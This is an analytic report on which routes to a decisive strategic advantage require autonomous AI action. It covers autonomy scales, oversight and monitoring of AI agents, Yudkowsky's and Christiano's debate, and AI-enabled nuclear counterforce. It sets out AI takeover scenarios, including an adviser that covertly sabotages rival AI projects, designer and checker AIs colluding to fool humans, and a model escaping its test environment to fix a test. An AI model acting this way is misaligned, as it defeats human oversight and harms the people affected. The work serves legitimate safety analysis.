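# Which routes to a decisive strategic advantage need autonomous AI action

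## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what does it mean for an AI to act on its own?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term comes from writing about superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and is common in debates about AI policy and arms races. Writers have proposed that superior AI could produce such a lead through new weapons, nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules), cyberattack, financial markets, persuasion or industrial growth.

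The routes differ in how much the AI would have to do by itself. A government might use a weapon designed by an AI but have human engineers and officers do everything else. An AI that secretly raised money and hired helpers would be acting without anyone's permission from the start. The difference matters because an AI's owners can decide whether to let it act independently, at least while they still control it.

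### What the holder must be able to do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", according to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter. The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (*Decisive strategic advantage*, EA Forum wiki). Grace also notes that all the copies of an AI together could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because the copies might work for different owners.

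Bostrom pairs the advantage with the idea of a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enforced itself once enough people had adopted it. The advantage is a capability that its holder could use to form a singleton, but the holder might choose not to.

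Bostrom therefore separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on possible routes, defines the advantage as having both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than one's own, while continuing one's own development. Under this definition, the same weapon can be decisive for one holder and useless to another. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might find acceptable but a democracy would not.

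This definition is stricter than Bostrom's about will, but arguably looser about domination, because halting rivals' technology falls short of ruling them. Pimpale does expect that halting it would eventually lead to ruling them. An enforceable treaty that put advanced AI into a single international project would meet the definition, with the project's collective leadership holding the advantage.

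The two definitions may give different answers about the early Cold War. Pimpale writes that only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. On Bostrom's definition, the country may have held a decisive advantage in those years, though readers argued about this under Grace's summary. One doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a Soviet Union that had survived the German invasion. On Pimpale's definition, the United States probably did not have a decisive advantage, because it lacked the will. Such reluctance restrains a holder only where people make the decision, and Grace reports Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage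 to form a singleton.

Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lower threshold called a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed along with it could have had a major advantage without having a decisive one. The lower threshold matters to Sotala because an AI might act before reaching the higher one. For example, if two AI systems could each win given enough time to prepare, each has a reason to act before the other does, even at poor odds.

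The lower bar is much easier to reach. Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence. Evidence that an AI could do terrible damage is therefore weak evidence that it, or its owner, could end up in charge. The rest of this report uses Bostrom's definition.

Policy writers now mostly use the term in a form that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. This is the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents with little effort or risk. It depends on the belief that the operators will keep the AI under control. People who expect similar AI progress but doubt that operators will keep control tend to predict human extinction instead. An AI under control in this sense could still act on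 its own, because its operators could keep the power to shut it down while letting it take a million steps between inspections.

### Six superpowers and the routes they feed

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" through which intelligence might turn into power. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter that introduces them, says that a skill qualifies only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any one security team would fall well short of this standard. The table gives the purpose Bostrom sees for each superpower. The last column, which matches the superpowers to routes, is an addition to his list.

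| Superpower | Purpose | Routes it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the AI's own intelligence | All of them, indirectly |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | All of them, especially where secrecy or timing matters |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, steering what others do | Persuasion; any route that needs recruited helpers |
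| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Cyberattack; theft of funds for other routes |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Weapons and nanotechnology; new machinery for industrial growth |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Financial markets and industrial growth |

Technology research produces a design, which can go unused until somebody decides to build it, while hacking and social manipulation act directly on other people's computers and minds. An AI can write a hacking plan or a persuasive script and leave a person to carry it out, but then the person does the hacking or talking, at human speed.

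The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the inference from intelligence to power in a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked what follows if a superintelligence compares to people as an elephant compares to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control mice. The objection suggests considering what an AI can gain control of as well as how intelligent it is, though it doesn't show that intelligence is powerless.

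### Three scales for comparing the routes

Pimpale proposes asking of every route which actors could take it, what materials it needs, how long the actor would have to control the AI, and what might counter it. These are good questions, but they leave out how much the AI must do without permission. The three scales below are this report's own attempt to measure that, and the divisions are rough.

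Independent action comes in four levels:

- The AI advises. It produces answers, designs or plans, and people do the rest.
- The AI acts after approval. It can carry out steps itself, but a person decides on each one beforehand and has a real chance to refuse.
- The AI acts under later review. It goes ahead, and a person checks afterwards and can stop it or reverse what it did.
- The AI acts alone. Nobody approves its steps, and nobody checks them in time to make a difference.

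Reviewing an action later is useful only if the action can still be reversed. A person who reads the log an hour after a missile launch can't undo the launch, so for irreversible steps the last two levels are effectively the same.

Resource access measures what the AI itself can direct. The scale runs from computers only, through money and accounts, to laboratories, factories and weapons. This is narrower than the materials a route requires. Pimpale observes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, bioweapons a wet laboratory (one for handling biological material) and cyberweapons only a computer. The AI behind any of these weapons can direct only the computer it runs on if a state supplies the rest.

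Deployment breadth is how many people, organisations or machines the AI must be working with before the route succeeds. It ranges from a single site to a whole economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, gives a reason to expect that broad deployment will often be necessary. A technology becomes more useful as it is deployed more widely, so small groups usually sell or lease what they invent, which erodes their lead. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

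One reader replied that the team need not outproduce the world and could instead target a well-chosen fraction of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. On these arguments, a narrow deployment could still succeed, but only with an enormous jump in capability or a very small target.

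An AI can be widely used but have little independence, or the reverse. For example, one AI might advise a billion people and do nothing else, while another runs a weapon at a single secure site with no one watching.

### How the first scale compares with a published one

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC takes its own levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is a good comparison because it also starts from what the human does.

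Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with an agent that has the same model and tools at each level and gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

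The two scales roughly match at their ends. At one end, an agent operated by its user gives advice and does some small chores. At the other, an agent whose user only observes is acting alone, unless the user switches it off in time. The middle levels are harder to match. Despite its name, Feng's "approver" level is much looser than the level at which an AI acts after approval, because the agent takes most steps without asking and seeks approval only for those it recognises as consequential. Feng and colleagues list recognising such steps reliably as an open problem. On the four-level scale, most of that agent's work falls under later review.

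Another difference is that the user in Feng's scheme can be an AI, so an agent that asks a second agent for permission at every turn has low autonomy. In this report, only a person's approval counts as supervision, so two AI systems that approve each other's steps are acting on their own.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of schemes for grading AI autonomy, compares two that use the word "consultant" differently. In the older scheme, by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant and does nothing until a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the human is the consultant and the agent leads. The schemes also differ on how autonomy relates to capability. Morris and colleagues suggest that higher autonomy arrives as capability progresses. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so a very able agent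 has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

Feng's position is more useful for judging routes to dominance. If the same AI can run at any level of autonomy, knowing how autonomous it is tells us little about what a route requires. A better measure is the most human involvement the route could bear before it became too slow or too visible, or before somebody refused. Feng and colleagues propose a test that finds the opposite limit. They start an agent with no help and add human involvement round by round until it succeeds, which shows the least involvement the agent needs.

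Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. Agency depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The resource scale draws much the same distinction, with factories and bank accounts in place of software tools.

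Human approval can be a mere formality. Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, such as an agent that could earn revenue if only someone clicked "approve". In practice, they say, its risks are similar to those of an agent that earns the money unaided. Sotala describes an extreme version, an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no manager will risk their job by going against it. The definition of approval above therefore includes a real chance to refuse. Some writers hold that advice could never be enough for world domination, but that is a separate dispute.

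### Building, using, and whose hands do the work

A route has a building phase, in which someone develops and produces the capability, and a use phase, in which someone uses it against rivals. Bostrom's takeover story, as outlined in *Superintelligence 8*, has a similar division, with an AI that first prepares covertly and then carries out its plan in the open. A route can need an AI to act on its own in one phase but not the other, which is easy to miss in Bostrom's story because the AI does both parts. The atomic bomb is an example of how much the two phases can differ.

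Scientists designed the atomic bomb, a state built it, and a president decided on its use. Building it was the most expensive part. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the project, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2 billion, almost 1% of GDP at the time, and its workforce at more than 100,000 people. Most of them were construction workers or plant operators, and many did not know what the plants were for. In July 1945 seventy scientists signed a petition asking that the bomb not be used until Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. The scientists did not control that decision. Grace's summary distinguishes more generally between the size of the group that works on a project and the size of the group that controls it.

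Suppose an AI had done the physicists' share of the work. In the building phase, it would have advised. It would have needed computers and, at a handful of sites, either laboratory access or people willing to run experiments for it. The state would have owned the factories. In the use phase, the AI need not have done anything. So an AI at the lowest level of independence in both phases could develop an arguably decisive technology, provided that a government supplied the labor and made the decisions.

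Now suppose the same 100,000 employees take their instructions from software, and no person above them chose the goal or could call the project off. The AI would still be acting on its own, even with people working at every bench. The score is lower when a person has the authority to stop the project and understands enough of the plan to know when to do so. A technician who follows written instructions for pay doesn't lower it, because the technician is supplying labour, which an AI with money can buy.

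The use phase can be very short. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when rivals know about them, from covert ones, which rivals would neutralise if they found out. The threat of using a public capability may be enough to make others back down, in which case the whole use phase could be one announcement by a head of state. A covert capability gives its holders nothing until they use it, and they can ask permission only in the time before the other side notices.

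## Could an AI that only gives advice be enough?

Writers on AI disagree about whether an AI that only advised, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did, could win its owner a decisive advantage today. Some expect that any plan strong enough to defeat the rest of the world would be too complicated for people to check and too fast for them to manage. Others point out that people already run huge projects that no single person understands, and think they could run AI the same way.

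### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes four types of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals. A tool is software with no goals of its own.

Oracles and tools only advise, while a sovereign acts alone or under later review. Genies are harder to classify, because one command may cover a million steps that nobody approves. Bostrom considered a genie that describes the likely outcome of a command and waits for confirmation before starting, but noted that a sovereign could do the same. The type of AI may therefore matter less than what people learn before they confirm.

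Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of a tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who apparently proposed it in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then summarises the result for its user, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can build either system around the same calculation.

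Gwern lists several problems that Bostrom saw with oracles. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even a safe oracle could serve a bad owner. The last problem matters most for world domination, because an AI that answered every question honestly could still help its owner defeat everyone else.

### An act strong enough to stop every rival

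In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument against relying on weak AI. His concern was survival rather than conquest. He expects that about two years after one project becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to. He concludes that the first project must use its AI to stop the others, and he calls this a pivotal act.

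Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy all the world's graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require, so that people could test their safety proposals against it. Someone who claims to have a safe and useful AI should be able to explain how it could shut down every GPU in the world and still be safe.

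Such an act would probably amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) points out that a lab with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly four premises:

1. Stopping every rival takes something that people can't do at present. Their opponents are about as strong as they are and don't want to be stopped.
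2. An AI that makes it possible must work out things about the world that people don't know.
3. People without that knowledge can't trace everything the plan would do, so they can't check it before carrying it out.
4. An AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't produce such a plan.

He concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists. To illustrate the third premise, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

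The argument is about safety. It implies that decisive uses need an autonomous AI only if approving a plan you can't check is the same as not approving it, which seems wrong. The people in the thirteenth century could refuse to build the air conditioner, or they could build it and enjoy the cold air without its inventor there. Likewise, with only advice from an AI, a government could build a weapon it didn't understand and gain whatever advantage the weapon gave. If Yudkowsky is right, following such advice would be extremely dangerous, but it might still be enough to win.

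An AI with aims of its own could design a plan that left itself in charge instead of its owners, and owners who couldn't check the plan wouldn't find out until too late. So an owner who wants to hold the advantage personally has to be able to check the plan or have good reason to trust the AI.

### Which plans can people check?

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. Recent mathematics is the best evidence for his view.

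In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. The result means a quantum computer never has an exponential advantage over an ordinary one on random data. The company's research system, running an Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified the proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check on the four final theorems and found no gaps or added assumptions.

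Lean can establish that a statement follows, but people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean meant the same as the published conjecture. AI models had written the formal statements as well as the proof, so they could in principle have proved something slightly different from what people wanted. One theorem also relied on an earlier result that nobody had formalised. But these checks take far less work than finding the proof, and experts have since worked through the proof and understood it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, considers the proof correct without fully understanding it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He mentioned both the Lean version and an explanation by leading researchers who had seen the solution early.

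The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme case. Its Lean code runs to about 17.4 million lines, according to the Romanian news article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, and mathematicians may need years to understand such proofs completely. People can rely on a result long before they understand it if a simple program can check it, even if Yudkowsky is right that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that field.

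Few military or political plans resemble proofs. A proof is valid however people react to it, and a faulty one does no harm while people check it. The table roughly orders what a strategist might ask an AI for, with the easiest to check at the top.

| Output | How people could check it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Run a proof checker and read the formal statement | Why the result is true |
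| Software with a proof that it meets its specification | Run the checker and read the specification | Whether the specification left something out |
| Design for a machine or weapon | Build a prototype and test it | Effects that the tests didn't measure |
| Plan of attack | Rehearse parts of it and hold war games | How the real opponent will respond |
| Political or economic strategy over many years | Compare early results with the forecast | Whether later steps serve somebody else's aims |

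Weapon designs are in the middle of the table, and people can check them more easily than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Engineers can test a design, fail and try again, although testing is slower than running a proof checker. The head of Physical Superintelligence made the same point about physics, where researchers have to confirm computed results by experiment. A plan of attack is harder to check, because nobody can rehearse all of it against the real enemy. On this account, people could check much of the building phase but only parts of the use phase.

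One weakness of the evidence from ordinary research is that engineers who test a colleague's design can usually assume the colleague wasn't trying to fool them. An AI with hidden aims might design something that passes every test and fails later. Gwern cites a simpler version of this problem from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the AI's summary of a plan leaves out the drawback people would have cared about most.

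Honest mistakes are a problem too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the software that serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain serious mistakes. People broadly agree on what success means for these tasks, but Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) observes that they may not agree on whether someone did a real job well even after it is finished. Judging a grand strategy would be an extreme example.

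### Speed and the number of decisions

Yudkowsky's GPU example seems to need an AI that acts alone, but mainly because it involves so many decisions. Machines hunting for every GPU on Earth would keep running into situations nobody had planned for, and people couldn't approve each response in time. This problem doesn't arise with a missile that follows a fixed course. The autonomy needed in the use phase therefore depends on how many decisions remain when it begins.

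Gwern makes the argument from speed using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people account for a fraction h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/s), which can never exceed 1/h. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

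By the same formula, human decisions limit the speedup of slow projects much less. If a weapons programme takes ten years and managers spend one of those years making decisions, an AI that did everything else instantly would cut the programme to one year, with humans still making every decision. That tenfold gain might well be enough, depending on what rivals could do in the meantime. But a person who takes a minute to approve each decision will lose a battle that depends on decisions made within a second.

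People who check an AI's decisions may also come to make those decisions worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players work with chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The example shows that having a person approve every move can make a strong system weaker, though chess may be a poor guide to strategy because its rules are fixed and a program can practise by playing millions of games.

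The best current evidence on the number of decisions comes from AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people.

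On the four-level scale, most of this work falls under later review rather than approval of each step, and much of the reviewing is automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform, and that the monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. An automated monitor screened the agents' actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human.

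If people had spent ten seconds approving each of those billion decisions, it would have taken about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 17,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed several times that number, so a determined government could find the staff. But the agents would spend much of their time waiting, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on a single step would have little idea where it was leading.

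Reviewing an AI's actions afterward is more acceptable in research than in war, because a team can usually undo a bad change to its software. It also seems compatible with fast progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the gain. People were still setting the direction during this period, though the estimated doubling is far short of the 10,000-fold productivity gain that Christiano thought a small team would need to outcompete the world.

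That human contribution may shrink as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes deciding which problems are worth working on as a task for the company's most senior people, but the company has tested Claude on smaller decisions about direction, asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

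### Directing a very capable AI without an agent in charge

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the debate relies too heavily on the idea of a single AI that either obeys or rebels. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to tasks, an approach that grew out of his earlier account of advanced AI as a collection of services. He expects AI to expand "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems.

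In Drexler's scheme, several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out separate tasks, each with a fixed budget and limited authority. Other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan. Drexler argues that large institutions already work like this, and that they have sent spacecraft to the Moon without anyone understanding every part.

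He also answers the worry that a capable AI will seek power. A system with a bounded task should use as few resources as it can, so it has no reason to accumulate more. Developers can freeze a model after training so that it doesn't change while it works. If the plan already includes later revisions, a system following it has no reason to resist being changed.

Only part of this scheme is advice. The models that draft plans give advice, but the systems that execute tasks act on their own within limits, and people often see the results only afterwards. If Drexler is right, a government could pursue an enormous project without letting an AI choose its aims, but it would still have to give up approving every step.

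The scheme also depends on AI systems checking each other honestly. Yudkowsky suspects that a sufficiently capable designer AI and checker AI would make a deal, perhaps one in which the design includes a benefit for the checker that no human would notice. Drexler replies that collusion requires a shared improper goal, and that developers can make it unlikely by using varied systems in opposing roles. His argument is plausible for current AI, but nobody has tested it on systems much more intelligent than their supervisors.

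*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents anyway. This omission is significant here because someone seeking domination has opponents trying to stop them. Drexler considers seeking domination a bad bet, because no country can be confident of winning an AI race.

Christiano objects instead that safety doesn't require a single dramatic act. AI that does what its owners want could reduce the danger by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. He expects AI to become very useful for such work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also expects early AI systems to develop impressive technology by combining many small tasks within large projects, at first with many people involved. People could check many of those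 tasks individually.

This weakens Yudkowsky's case that somebody must carry out a pivotal act. It is less relevant to whether such an act would need autonomous AI. Christiano is also wary of AI that only gives advice. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were running on a server farm somewhere. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which doesn't specify what form the protection would take. A permanent defence might need more autonomy than a single act, because it would have to respond to attacks whenever they came.

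A third possibility is to build a less general AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that a project seeking a decisive advantage may be much safer if it aims at a specific strategic capability than if it builds superintelligence first and then has it invent some unspecified advantage. A specific target might allow the project to keep its AI less capable and so less likely to escape control. They also ask whether a developer could use AI that merely replaced human workers to gain a large economic lead and turn that lead into stable control.

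Barnett and Scher raise these as questions for research, and they oppose the strategy as a whole. They work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and favour an international halt to dangerous AI development. Yudkowsky would probably doubt that the AI could stay narrow. He argues that abilities generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. Sotala cautions that an AI could be dangerous with only the abilities relevant to a takeover, even if it were mediocre at everything else. A narrow AI might make human approval easier to maintain, but only if its ability isn't something like manipulating people.

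### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if advice would be enough, the owners of an advisory AI might turn it into an agent. Gwern gives two reasons to expect this. One is that people usually want the result more than the advice. An investor, for example, wants profits more than suggestions about which shares to buy. An AI that delivers the result directly will tend to displace one that gives its user a list of options.

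The other reason is that the ability to act makes an AI better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. As a simple example of the benefit, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only communicating, so with enough experience it should never do worse than the tool.

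*Tools want to become agents* considers how a planning tool might recommend that its owner let it act. The owner asks for the best plan that uses the resources they control. These include the AI itself, which may be more effective than anything else they have, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The owner could refuse, but would be rejecting the option that a trusted adviser had ranked first.

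Gwern's prediction has mostly held, and developers now run tens of thousands of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers can't prevent this shift toward agents just by wanting docile tools, because training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

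But Gwern's argument is about competition between systems of similar quality. Someone with a lead large enough to be decisive can be slower than necessary and still stay ahead. If one country had a superhuman adviser and its rivals had nothing comparable, the delay from human approval might not matter. The pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest when the race is close.

### The adviser nobody dares to overrule

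People can also lose control of a system that remains officially a tool. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google begins to base its product launches and strategy on the recommendations of an AI adviser that is "confined but effectively in control". The company grows more powerful, and the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable actions, until society can no longer stop the company. The adviser also writes hard-to-understand code that finds and subtly sabotages other organisations' AI projects, and Google ends up as the dominant world power.

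Google's managers could have rejected any of the recommendations, but none dared to. The sabotage code was more than advice once it was running, but it could run only because people had accepted software they couldn't check. Although the AI formally stayed at the lowest level of independence, in practice it had chosen the company's course, and it isn't clear whether Google or the AI held the advantage.

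A record of unbroken agreement doesn't prove that this has happened, because sensible managers would also follow advice that was always good. A company could test its managers by occasionally mixing in proposals that its own experts knew to be bad. The test would work only while those experts could still recognise a bad proposal, and they could lose that skill after years of following the adviser.

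## Could AI-designed weapons break nuclear deterrence while people stay in command?

To dominate the world, a country would have to be able to overcome nuclear-armed rivals. AI could help by designing better sensors, missiles and missile defences, and people could approve nearly all of that work before anyone built or used the results. The main exception is shooting down missiles, which leaves no time to approve each shot. It is much less certain that the weapons would be good enough to overcome those rivals.

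### Why the second strike has to fail

A nuclear power can usually strike back after an attack. This ability, called second-strike capability, deters attacks. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, says that fear of retaliation has made it hard for states to impose their will fully on nuclear-armed rivals.

Retaliation can deter an attack even if it isn't large enough to win the war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk a major city to do so. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They also think the military gain would have to come very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual one.

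A disarming first strike destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can retaliate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes such a strike as nearly impossible today. An attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles aren't fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the rival launches.

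Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* examines what would have to change for such a strike to succeed. The attacker would have to find most of the nuclear forces that move or hide, hit the fixed ones before anyone could order a reply, and intercept whatever the surviving forces launched. The better the attacker did one of these, the less well it would have to do the others. Pimpale set the scenario in the mid-2030s and assumed AI would keep improving at roughly the pace of the past few years, but the military obstacles are the same whenever the AI arrives.

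### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons sit in places its rivals know about, such as silos, ports and airfields. The exceptions are submarines on patrol. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks, but normally keep them in garrisons until a crisis. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

The United States may once have come close to finding every enemy submarine. In the mid-1980s, the commander of its Pacific Fleet said the fleet could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where they were. Submarines have since become quieter. In 2018, a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the navy could reliably find even China's submarines, which are noisier than Russia's, in a crisis.

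Specialists disagree about whether new technology will favour submarines or the forces hunting them. As Pimpale reports, the political scientists Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would help the hunters. Stefanick studied the emerging technologies in more depth in 2025 and concluded that submarines had more to gain over the next 20 years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about ordinary progress, but thinks a large lead in AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

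AI could greatly improve the software that picks a submarine's faint signals out of the noise, but physics would still limit detection. For example, a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect it from only ten times as far away. Clouds and sea ice block laser detection, and the ocean's own noise limits what microphones can pick up. Pimpale expects an attacker would need several methods at once, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could build the surveillance system in two to four years.

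Finding all of the submarines is also much harder than finding most of them. The United States normally had eight or nine missile submarines at sea when Lieber and Press studied the question in 2006. If an attacker has a 90% chance of locating each of eight submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 43% chance of locating all eight. At 99% for each, the chance rises to 92%.

Trucks are easier to find. Radar satellites can already spot moving vehicles of that size, and Pimpale reports that the United States plans to start launching satellites for continuous tracking in 2028. But the defender's remedies are cheap too. Within months, it could cover patrol roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric, or send out decoys.

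### Striking before anyone can order a reply

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could reach even the most inland targets in about ten. Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to process a warning and respond. Much of Russia's silo-based force might therefore be destroyed before they gave an order. In Lieber and Press's 2006 scenario, the United States attacked 799 Russian targets with 2,890 warheads.

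This part of the plan depends least on AI, because the missiles and submarines already exist. The defender might also take longer to launch than it intends. The United States, Russia and China all allow themselves to launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands, but an American official said in 1997 that US policy was to wait for actual detonations. Several false alarms during the Cold War show why leaders might hesitate. An attacker could prolong the delay with a cyberattack on command systems.

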